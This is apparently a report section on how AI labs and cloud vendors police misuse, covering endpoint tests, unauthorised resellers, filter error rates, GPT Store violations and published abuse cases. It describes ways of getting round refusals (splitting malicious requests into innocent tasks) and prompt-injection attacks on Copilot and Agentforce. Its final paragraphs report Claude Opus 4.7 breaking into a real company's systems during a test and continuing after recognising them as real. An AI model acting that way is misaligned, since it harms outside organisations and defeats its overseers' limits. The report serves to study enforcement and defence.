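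AWS keeps prompts for Claude Fable 5.2 because Anthropic insists, but doesn't keep them for Claude Opus 4.8. This is some evidence of indifference to enforcement, since a stricter company might have kept them for both. But Fable is the more capable model, so AWS might have treated it differently anyway, and keeping fewer prompts also protects customers' privacy.

In June 2026, however, Amazon warned the White House about weaknesses in Anthropic's Fable 5, even though Anthropic had supplied more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter (Fortune, 2026). A company indifferent to safety would probably have kept quiet. But Amazon also sells its own models, so safety may not have been its only motive.

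Neither view holds as a general rule. A diversified vendor is hurt less by losing sales of one model, but it has more other business to lose if the customer leaves. Amazon also has a large investment in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic's shares rise. This gives it some reason to keep Claude customers happy, but also a reason to prevent a disaster that would make the shares worthless. A better test would compare how often Anthropic and AWS suspend similar customers for similar misuse of the same model.

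### Rules that keep out rivals

A company that can refuse customers for safety reasons can also refuse them because they compete with it. According to Varun Mohan, chief executive of the programming-tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models in June 2025 with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

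Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that served Claude and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, another company bought it in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

Anthropic gave commercial reasons and did not claim that Windsurf was unsafe, so this was not an abuse of safety rules. But if Anthropic had cited its Usage Policy, the effect on Windsurf would have been the same, and outsiders would have found the claim hard to check. A choice of vendors gives a business some protection against such decisions, though it also helps fraudsters get around bans.

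Some rules serve both safety and a lab's competitive interests. Anthropic gave security reasons for barring Chinese-owned companies, but the rule also denied Claude to Chinese companies developing rival models. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That loss is substantial next to 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, so the security reasons are harder to dismiss as a pretext.

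Vendors favour their own products too. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Amazon had told its engineers to use Kiro, its own coding tool, and had said it did not plan to support additional tools from other companies. In February 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon's engineers needed approval to use Claude Code on live products, even though AWS sells Claude to its customers. Microsoft also limited its staff's use of Fable 5 that year, but it did so because of Anthropic's data retention. An employer may choose its staff's tools for any lawful reason, but Amazon's choices show that a vendor may want a rival's model to do less well even while earning money from selling that model.

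A regulator could look for signs that a safety rule is really aimed at competitors. For example, if AWS suspended a customer for using Claude in a way that it allowed with Nova, AWS should be able to explain the difference. Giving the customer written reasons and a chance to appeal to someone outside the sales team would also help. But a company that has found a real attacker may have good reason not to explain how it found them.

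### Whom businesses trust and how they buy

Many businesses first bought AI through their cloud providers because they trusted them more than the labs. In a 2024 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, corporate leaders worried more about labs mishandling their data than about their cloud providers mishandling it. They also wanted to avoid a long purchasing process. More than half of those that used models through an API used one hosted by their cloud provider. In the firm's 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, more were comfortable buying directly from labs, partly because they could get new models sooner.

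Anthropic's marketplace sales grew up to 2025, which shows that cloud companies remained important even as trust in labs grew. Convenience may explain much of this, since an existing AWS customer can easily add Claude, whatever it thinks of Anthropic.

Other data show which labs businesses choose. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on large language models. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp sees only its own customers' payments. If a business bought Claude through its AWS bill, Ramp would presumably see a payment to AWS rather than Anthropic.

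Spending figures cannot show whether buyers want strict enforcement. A bank may choose Claude because it expects Anthropic to keep out criminals, or because Claude writes better code. Price also affects buyers' choices. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the household technology company Mill, told Axios that some open models were as good as the labs' models and cost less. He called the risk of businesses switching to them "existential". If Rogers is right, a lab that adds intrusive checks could lose honest customers to models that nobody monitors.

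## Tests and audits of models and products sold by intermediaries

A vendor that resells a model could alter it to save money, add or leave out a filter, or build it into a product that behaves differently. A business that buys Claude from AWS probably assumes that it gets the same model and safeguards as it would from Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell from contracts and company filings whether a vendor has made such changes, but they can test for some of them by sending prompts and studying the answers.

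### Testing whether an endpoint serves the right model

Running a large model is expensive. A vendor can cut the cost by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. It might also fine-tune the model, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated. Any of these changes could alter the answers without the customer knowing. A single odd answer proves little, because a model often answers the same prompt differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared many answers at once. Their test has four steps:

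1. Ask a trusted copy of the model and the vendor's endpoint to respond to the same prompts several times each. The main version used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and asked for ten continuations of each.
2. Take the answers to each prompt two at a time, and score every pair by how many positions in the text match.
3. Average the scores for pairs within the trusted sample (A), pairs within the vendor's sample (B), and pairs with one answer from each (C). The distance between the two samples is A + B − 2C.
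4. Draw two samples from the trusted copy, calculate the distance between them, and repeat this many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces. If the vendor's distance is larger than almost all of these, the vendor is probably serving something different.

For example, if A is 0.30, B is 0.32 and C is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.12. If the vendor served the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

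Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it detected the typical change 77.4% of the time, with false alarms limited to at most 5% of tests. It could also detect a small amount of fine-tuning, even when the prompts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data. It was much worse at detecting the mildest form of quantization.

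In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies. Each served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run trusted copies for comparison. Many companies store weights at half precision, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and half-precision versions. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon Bedrock on three, while Microsoft's Azure passed every test. The answers from one of Perplexity's models differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

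A failed test means the answers differ, but not that they are less safe. Amazon may have quantized the models or run them with different software, and the researchers did not test refusals. The results are more than two years old, and Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. Still, the results show that customers can't assume that even a large, authorised cloud serves an unaltered model.

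Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders have no trusted copy of the model, but they could use Anthropic's API as the reference and compare Bedrock with it. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and checks how highly a reference model would have ranked each token. If the models match, the ranks follow a predictable pattern. The test requires the reference model's internal probabilities, which Anthropic has and AWS's customers don't, so Anthropic could check Bedrock from an ordinary customer account without asking AWS for data.

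Comparing text may miss changes in AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. *AgentProv* (2026) adapts the test to agents by comparing how often a trusted service and a suspect one choose each tool when given the same tasks. Tool choice could matter more than wording for the insurer's claims assistant, because a slightly altered model might write the same letters but more often use a tool that closes a claim.

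### Unofficial resellers

Unlike the large clouds, some companies and individuals resell labs' models without permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied these "shadow APIs". The services claim to offer models such as GPT-5 or Gemini, do not say how they get them, and let customers get around the labs' regional restrictions.

The researchers searched the published code behind academic papers and found 17 of these services, which had supplied models for 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. The study left out documented channels such as Azure, so its results don't apply to the large clouds.

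Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services, or 24 endpoints in all. They sent each endpoint a set of questions that different models tend to answer differently, and matched the replies against a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 looked like a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones. At two of the services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Some mismatches were less alarming, such as two services that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash but seemed to supply the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

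This method cannot prove which model is behind an endpoint. To measure its error rate, the researchers set up three endpoints that served the advertised model and three that secretly served another. The method wrongly flagged the first group 3% of the time and missed the second 5% of the time. One or two of the 11 mismatches could be mistakes, but most are probably real.

Customers of these services can get much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the three resellers. The researchers also sent harmful requests, using several known attacks on models' safeguards, and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Answers through resellers were sometimes more harmful and sometimes less. Under one attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. Under another, Gemini 2.5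 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. The lower score might come from a different model or an extra filter. Either way, a reseller's customer could not learn how safe the service is from Google's tests of its own model.

Some resellers don't pay for access. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined software that turns free access meant for people using a chatbot or coding tool into an API for other programs. On the code-sharing website GitHub, they found 513 such projects that used 64 AI services between them. Developers created 93% of the projects in 2026. About half of the projects used the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

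Vendors and their customers are also exposed. Hou and colleagues mention Poison Claude, a service that advertised cheap AI obtained by pooling promotional credits from AWS, and a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer service chatbot into an assistant for programmers. If the insurer's public chatbot were repurposed in the same way, AWS would see only that the insurer was sending more requests. The insurer would be better placed to notice that the chatbot was getting requests for help with Python.

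Hou and colleagues found terms for 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of those already explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, either outright or under certain conditions.

| Practice | Services that restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 |
| Redistributing the service | 50 |
| Getting around usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing accounts | 48 |
| Using several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly | 35 |

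Finding the people who break these rules is harder. About 19% of the 1,588 routes that Hou and colleagues traced through the software could choose or rotate between accounts, so a company that checks each account separately might see nothing unusual. The researchers counted software projects, not users or requests, so they cannot say how much traffic gets through this way.

### How well filters catch harmful content

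On an authorised cloud, a vendor can add its own filters to the safeguards the lab trained into the model. A filter can fail by missing harmful content or by flagging harmless content. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in five commercial services that detect hate speech, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google's cloud business and Google's sister company Jigsaw.

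In a test of five moderation services with about five million queries, OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest. All five often missed hate speech that used coded language instead of slurs. They also flagged posts that argued against hate speech, apparently because the posts contained words such as "black". OpenAI, the lab in the group, therefore had no clear advantage over every vendor. But websites also use these services to moderate what people post, and hate speech is a small part of what a business AI service needs to detect, so the results may not hold for malware or fraud.

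A general-purpose model can also act as a filter when asked whether a text is harmful. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares this approach with guard models, which are smaller models built only for filtering. The table gives average error rates across several sets of test questions.

| Filter | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
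| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |

WildGuard and Aegis made fewer errors of both kinds than the average general-purpose model. These guard models are small and anyone can download them, so a vendor doesn't need a lab's best model to build a decent filter. In the theory of Laufer and colleagues, a lab can cut back on safety if the vendor can make up the difference. The table suggests that vendors can do so for ordinary filtering, but it doesn't show whether they could replace a lab's classifiers for specialised dangers such as biological weapons.

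The two guard models with the fewest false alarms missed the most harmful content. *TRACE* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 18 guard models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. It was much less reliable when checking a model's reasoning or final answers.

Even when a filter's error rates are below 10%, most of the prompts it flags can be harmless, because most business use is harmless. If a vendor screened a million prompts with PolyGuard-8B and one in a thousand was harmful, the filter would catch about 904 of the 1,000 harmful prompts but also flag about 91,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged prompt in a hundred would be harmful. The real share might be higher, since test questions may include more borderline cases than office work does. But a vendor that suspended every customer whose prompts were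 flagged would mostly punish honest customers. The vendor needs a further check before suspending anyone, and usually needs to keep the flagged prompts long enough to carry it out.

Filters also work less well in some languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and filters, including products from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using material that native speakers wrote or checked. On general safety questions, the average score for judging prompts was 5.7 points out of 100 lower in those languages than in English, and the worst results were in Tamil and Burmese. Scores were much lower, in both English and the local languages, for requests to write content that would be harmful in a particular culture. A vendor with customers in Myanmar should not rely on error rates measured in English.

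None of these studies compares how often the same model refuses requests on Bedrock, Foundry and Google's cloud, or how well each company monitors the model's use. The endpoint tests did not measure refusals on the large clouds, and the filter tests did not examine complete cloud services. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether Claude is easier to misuse through AWS than through Anthropic.

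Comparing refusals would be fairly simple. A researcher could adapt Gao and colleagues' test, sending the same prompts to Claude through Anthropic, AWS and Google and comparing how often Claude refuses on each service. The model version and filter settings would have to match. Monitoring is harder to test because its effects may appear only after days of misuse, if at all. A researcher would have to break the rules repeatedly from test accounts and wait to see which companies noticed. That would require the companies' permission, and ideally the staff who review accounts would not know about the test.

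### What companies disclose about their agents

Most businesses use AI through finished products, so testing the model alone can miss important risks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, most of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as test results and built-in protections, and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

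| Type of agent | Examples | Number of agents | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, HubSpot Breeze | 13 | 66% |
| Browser | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | 5 | 60% |
| Chat | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code | 12 | 44% |

The agents that businesses use to automate their work had the least public safety information. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about outside testing. Only four agents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, had a safety report on the agent itself rather than just the model inside it. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories.

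Labs therefore seem to disclose more than vendors, but the type of product also matters. Salesforce and Zapier sell tools that businesses use to build their own agents, and they generally make safeguards optional. OpenAI does much the same with its tool, AgentKit. Microsoft, mainly a vendor in this market, was among the companies with the most thorough safety reporting.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets customers set up Breeze agents by filling in templates. By default an agent needs a person's approval before it acts, but the customer can turn this off, and some agents then run automatically whenever data changes. HubSpot says it adds a protective layer to the model and has had a security firm try to break into the system, but it doesn't publish the results. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use and that the customer can't inspect the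 model. The customer could not learn from a lab's safety report on its model whether it was safe to turn off approval.

The index measures only what companies publish. A company may test its agents thoroughly but keep the results private, perhaps sharing them with large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantial comments. A small business choosing an agent would probably have no more information than the researchers did.

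### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI lets people create custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions, uploading files and connecting other software. They can publish these GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI made the model, runs it, sets the rules and reviews each GPT before publication, so it can enforce its rules without relying on a vendor. If labs always enforced their rules strictly, few GPTs in the store would break them.

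Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 of these chatbots in three areas where OpenAI had clear restrictions. Their software sent each chatbot five direct requests, and another AI model judged the answers. Its judgments closely matched those of human reviewers in an earlier check. A chatbot failed if any answer broke the policy, and 58.7% failed.

The failure rate depended heavily on the subject. Of the chatbots offering romance, 98% failed, because OpenAI did not allow romance as a chatbot's main purpose. About two-thirds of the academic chatbots failed, mainly by writing essays or completing assignments. Only 7.4% of the cybersecurity chatbots failed, often on requests that didn't say whether the people affected had consented. OpenAI may have put more effort into preventing computer crime than into preventing homework help, which would be sensible.

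Rodriguez and colleagues then sent the same requests to the ordinary GPT-4 model. They could repeat the test for 688 chatbots, of which 382 had failed. GPT-4 also failed in 348 of those cases. The researchers conclude that most violations came from the underlying model and that customisation mainly strengthened existing tendencies. This is good evidence that safeguards missing from a model will also be missing from products built on it. It is less clear that GPT-4 broke the same rule, because OpenAI banned chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", and a general assistant that goes along with one romantic request isn't dedicated to romance.

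When the researchers reported the violations by email, OpenAI replied after five days and asked them to fill in a public form for each chatbot, which they considered impractical for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the chatbots they had reported were gone. The researchers had tested all 782 chatbots for $10.06, or just over a cent each, so cost does not explain the weak enforcement. OpenAI should have been an excellent gatekeeper here by Kraakman's standard of detecting misconduct at a reasonable cost.

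Medical chatbots in the store had similar problems in January 2026. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 of them and assessed 1,500, including the 1,000 most used. An AI model read each chatbot's name, description and suggested questions, and scored how likely it was to break OpenAI's policies. Overall, 49.8% scored above the researchers' threshold for a violation. The share was higher among the most popular chatbots (54.3%) than among the least used (33.6%).

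These scores are less direct evidence than Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, because they depend on how a chatbot advertises itself rather than on what it does. For example, a chatbot called "Instant Diagnosis" might refuse to diagnose anyone. The percentage also depends on the threshold, which the researchers set with a statistical method that divides scores into two groups. However, human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the automated judgements they checked.

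OpenAI requires chatbots that send data to other companies to link to a privacy policy, but it does not check what the policy says, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). Some links were broken or led only to a company's home page. Ogundoyin and colleagues found 170 medical chatbots with such connections, and 57% of them had no privacy policy that a user could open. An earlier, much larger survey, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), covered 4,592 of these connections and found that only 5.8% clearly disclosed the data they collected. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited.

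### Open-weight models without a gatekeeper

OpenAI could remove every one of those chatbots. Labs that publish their models' weights cannot remove downloaded copies, and many don't even tell users which uses are forbidden. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Almost all had a model card, a page that describes the model and its limits, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to a usage policy.

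That figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting those models would bring the share to about 40%. But a policy that users never see is unlikely to influence them, and US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that people had no fair chance to notice.

The licence can also contradict the policy. About 61% of the models had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0, which let people use, change and share a model for almost any purpose. If a lab gives everyone that right and then uses a separate web page to ban surveillance, a user can argue that the licence overrides the ban. Meta avoids this conflict by making its usage policy part of the Llama licence, which gives it a stronger legal case against anyone who breaks the policy.

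Chae and colleagues recommend standard usage policies, licences that include them, and model cards that explain how a model behaves in safety tests. These changes would help honest businesses follow the rules and might help a lab sue someone who broke them, but they would not let the lab detect misuse or switch off a downloaded model. When a business uses Qwen through Bedrock, AWS can detect misuse and cut off access. A vendor may therefore be the only company able to enforce any rules for open-weight models, and only for customers who rent the model instead of running it themselves.

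## What enforcement records and incidents show

Outsiders can test what a filter would miss, but to learn whether anyone acts on what it catches, they depend mostly on what companies publish about the misuse they find. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish case studies. Among vendors, Microsoft has described one case in detail because it took the people involved to court. Campaign groups and security researchers have revealed other problems.

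### Cases and counts from the labs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected Russian spies used Claude to rebuild their malware each time security software recognised it. A group in Yemen used it to write guidance software for rockets. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were AI characters posing as people. In two weeks of April, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and warns that they are not typical, so they can't show how common each kind of misuse is.

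Anthropic comes closer to a count in a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned other accounts in that period too, but chose these because it knew enough about the attackers' techniques to classify them. Anthropic also publishes half-yearly reports on governments' requests for data, but these don't measure how much misuse the company finds.

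OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added more case studies, including romance scams and four covert influence campaigns.

The 832 accounts and the 40 networks can't be meaningfully compared, because one network can use many accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to write fake political news, which would count as 29 accounts but only one network.

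### How the labs found the misuse

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence campaigns, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic found seven of them through its own monitoring and investigations. It can catch such campaigns early because people use Claude to plan them and write the material, whereas a social media company usually sees only the finished posts.

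Anthropic learned of the other two from tips. All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a Kenyan operation after seeing similar activity return to its own platform.

Such warnings matter because people who misuse AI often use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who did this, and the 2025 report of the same title describes a campaign, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A company that looks only at its own traffic would see only part of such an operation and might think that part harmless.

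Claude refused some requests, but persistent users got round its refusals. An Iranian spyware developer made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. When the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, the safeguards worked less well. On the dating apps, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was visible only to someone who looked at the whole business.

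Banning an account often had limited effect. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that would monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system ran on a local model, so the ban did not disable it.

Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool.

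### Stolen keys and hidden users

Some attackers steal customers' API keys instead of opening their own accounts, often finding the keys in published code or in apps. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker's software switched between keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14.

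A ban is a poor response to this kind of theft. If someone stole the insurer's key and used it to attack a hospital, the requests would appear to come from the insurer. Closing the account would stop the attack, but it would also shut down the claims assistant. The insurer could replace the key with only a short interruption, and it might be the first to notice an unexpected bill, so the provider's most useful step would probably be to call the insurer.

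Resellers can also hide users from the labs. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content. Anthropic says the blocked request would normally have gone through that platform, so it may have found the platform partly by luck.

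Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The platform's developers had also programmed it to send biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. As Kraakman's theory predicts, a ban does little when the misuser can turn to another provider.

The platform's users continued to reach Claude through what Anthropic calls zero-data-retention partners. Anthropic does not name these partners, so they may or may not include a large cloud provider. In its case studies of cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, weapons and biology, Anthropic does not trace any misuse of Claude to Bedrock, Google's cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

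That doesn't mean Claude is safer on those services. Anthropic normally receives no prompts from Claude on Bedrock, so it could not find misuse there the way it found most of these cases. It would need a tip from AWS or someone outside. Anthropic monitors some cloud marketplace use itself, but these marketplaces bring in a large share of its revenue, so its reports could miss a large part of how businesses use Claude.

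In the case studies, some misusers rented computers from cloud providers. One hacker used ten AWS machines to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, and the dating studio ran its systems on Google Cloud. If someone had told AWS and Google what the computers were doing, they could have disrupted these operations, even though the operators had not bought Claude from them.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

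In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that outsiders had broken into its Azure OpenAI Service, according to the security news site teiss. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected login details that customers had accidentally exposed. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities.

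In January 2025 Masada announced in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft had sued in a federal court in Virginia, in a case aimed at people who build tools to get round AI safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website used by the group it was suing. The Record reported that some members then began to blame each other, and that people in the group's chat channels published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police.

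A usage policy is little help against thieves who never agreed to it. Microsoft (2025) instead relied on laws against racketeering, interference with contracts and trespass to property, because the group had broken into its computers. OpenAI made the models but did not run those computers, so it would probably have had a weaker case. Microsoft also held the account records that could show which customers' logins the group had used. A vendor therefore seems better placed than the lab to investigate and sue when someone breaks into a service the vendor runs.

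One lawsuit can't show how well Microsoft deals with ordinary misuse. Microsoft took seven months to go from discovering the break-in to naming the developers, and few cases would justify that much legal work. teiss also reported evidence that the group had targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It isn't clear from the lawsuit whether those companies noticed or, if so, what they did.

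Other information from vendors is harder to compare with the labs' reports. AWS's description of abuse detection on Bedrock covers what its systems look for, but not how many customers it has warned or suspended. Google has reported on how state-backed hackers use Gemini, but Google built that model, so those reports reveal little about how it polices the use of Claude.

Vendors can also see attacks from the victims' side. The suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's report took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's security researchers described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account. Anthropic had seen the attackers building and running their tools with Claude, so each company had evidence that would have helped the other.

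### The FoloToy teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells Kumma, a teddy bear that uses an AI model to talk to children. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), examined Kumma and other AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The National (2025) reported that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in depth, in some cases for more than ten minutes. The bear was using OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time.

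OpenAI suspended FoloToy about a week after PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and said FoloToy had broken OpenAI's policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy took the bear off the market and carried out a safety audit.

eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the bear was soon being sold again. It is less clear whether OpenAI restored FoloToy's access to its models. In late November FoloToy's website let customers choose GPT-5.1 to run the bear, so Futurism concluded that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1 the following March, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

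FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer had access to. Or it may have opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes, as Landymore suggests in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. It could also have bought access from Microsoft or an unofficial reseller. OpenAI could settle the matter by finding out which model the bear uses, but it has not publicly explained the discrepancy. Because outsiders can't verify the suspension, it does little to reassure parents.

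In March 2026 PIRG tested how easily a toymaker could get access to AI models by having its researchers sign up as developers with five labs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

PIRG's researchers built a simulated children's teddy bear on Anthropic's platform despite that question, and also built one each on Google's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Each took them less than 15 minutes. Asking still helps, because the lab then knows which accounts to watch. R.J. Cross, who led the research, told Landymore that an AI company should at least keep a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children.

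The labs' rules on toys also differ from their rules on chatbots. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets several toymakers build its models into products for children that young and makes the toymakers responsible for keeping the children safe. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Gemini, and Google could have found those claims with a web search.

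OpenAI says it runs classifiers to protect minors, and if the bear was using its API, OpenAI would have processed the conversations that shocked PIRG. But a classifier might not detect from the text that the user was a child. PIRG's researchers knew the product was meant for children because they had bought it as a teddy bear. They could also judge an entire conversation, including how it drifted from harmless questions to sexual ones.

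Outsiders can pressure a company as well as inform it. OpenAI acted after PIRG's findings became news, just as Microsoft restricted an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud after newspaper reports. A California state senator, in a letter to OpenAI and the toymaker Mattel, cited the bear as a warning about their planned products and mentioned a bill to ban AI toy sales for four years (California State Senate, 2026).

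However, PIRG could test Kumma only because anyone can buy one. Campaign groups have no such access to the insurer's claims assistant, and a policyholder sees only the letter it produces. Outside tests are therefore most useful for consumer products, and leave much of the AI that businesses use for their own work unchecked.

### Failures by vendors and labs

Vendors' assistants can leak data even if nobody breaks the usage policy. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant will read. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email instructions to an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, it might read the email, follow the instructions and send company data to the attacker. That September Noma Security disclosed a similar flaw in Salesforce's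 Agentforce, which an attacker could exploit by filling in a Salesforce customer's online contact form.

Microsoft and Salesforce fixed these flaws, and Microsoft said the one in Copilot had not affected any customers. A lab can train its model to ignore suspicious instructions, but the vendor decides which files the assistant can open and where it can send data. The vendors are therefore mostly responsible for these two flaws. Outside researchers found both by looking for them, so the two cases don't show how often leaks occur.

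A Russian-speaking criminal group has used the same trick in a real attack. It hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system handed over the company's API keys for several labs' models. The group then attacked about 30 other AI companies in four days, according to Anthropic.

Labs can expose customers' data too. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, of secretly passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Some requests contained sensitive information. A business that chose Moonshot after checking its privacy terms would not have known that its data was going to another company.

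Anthropic's most serious disclosure concerned its safety tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had given the models hacking exercises to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's network. It told them they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

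In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the systems as real but continued.

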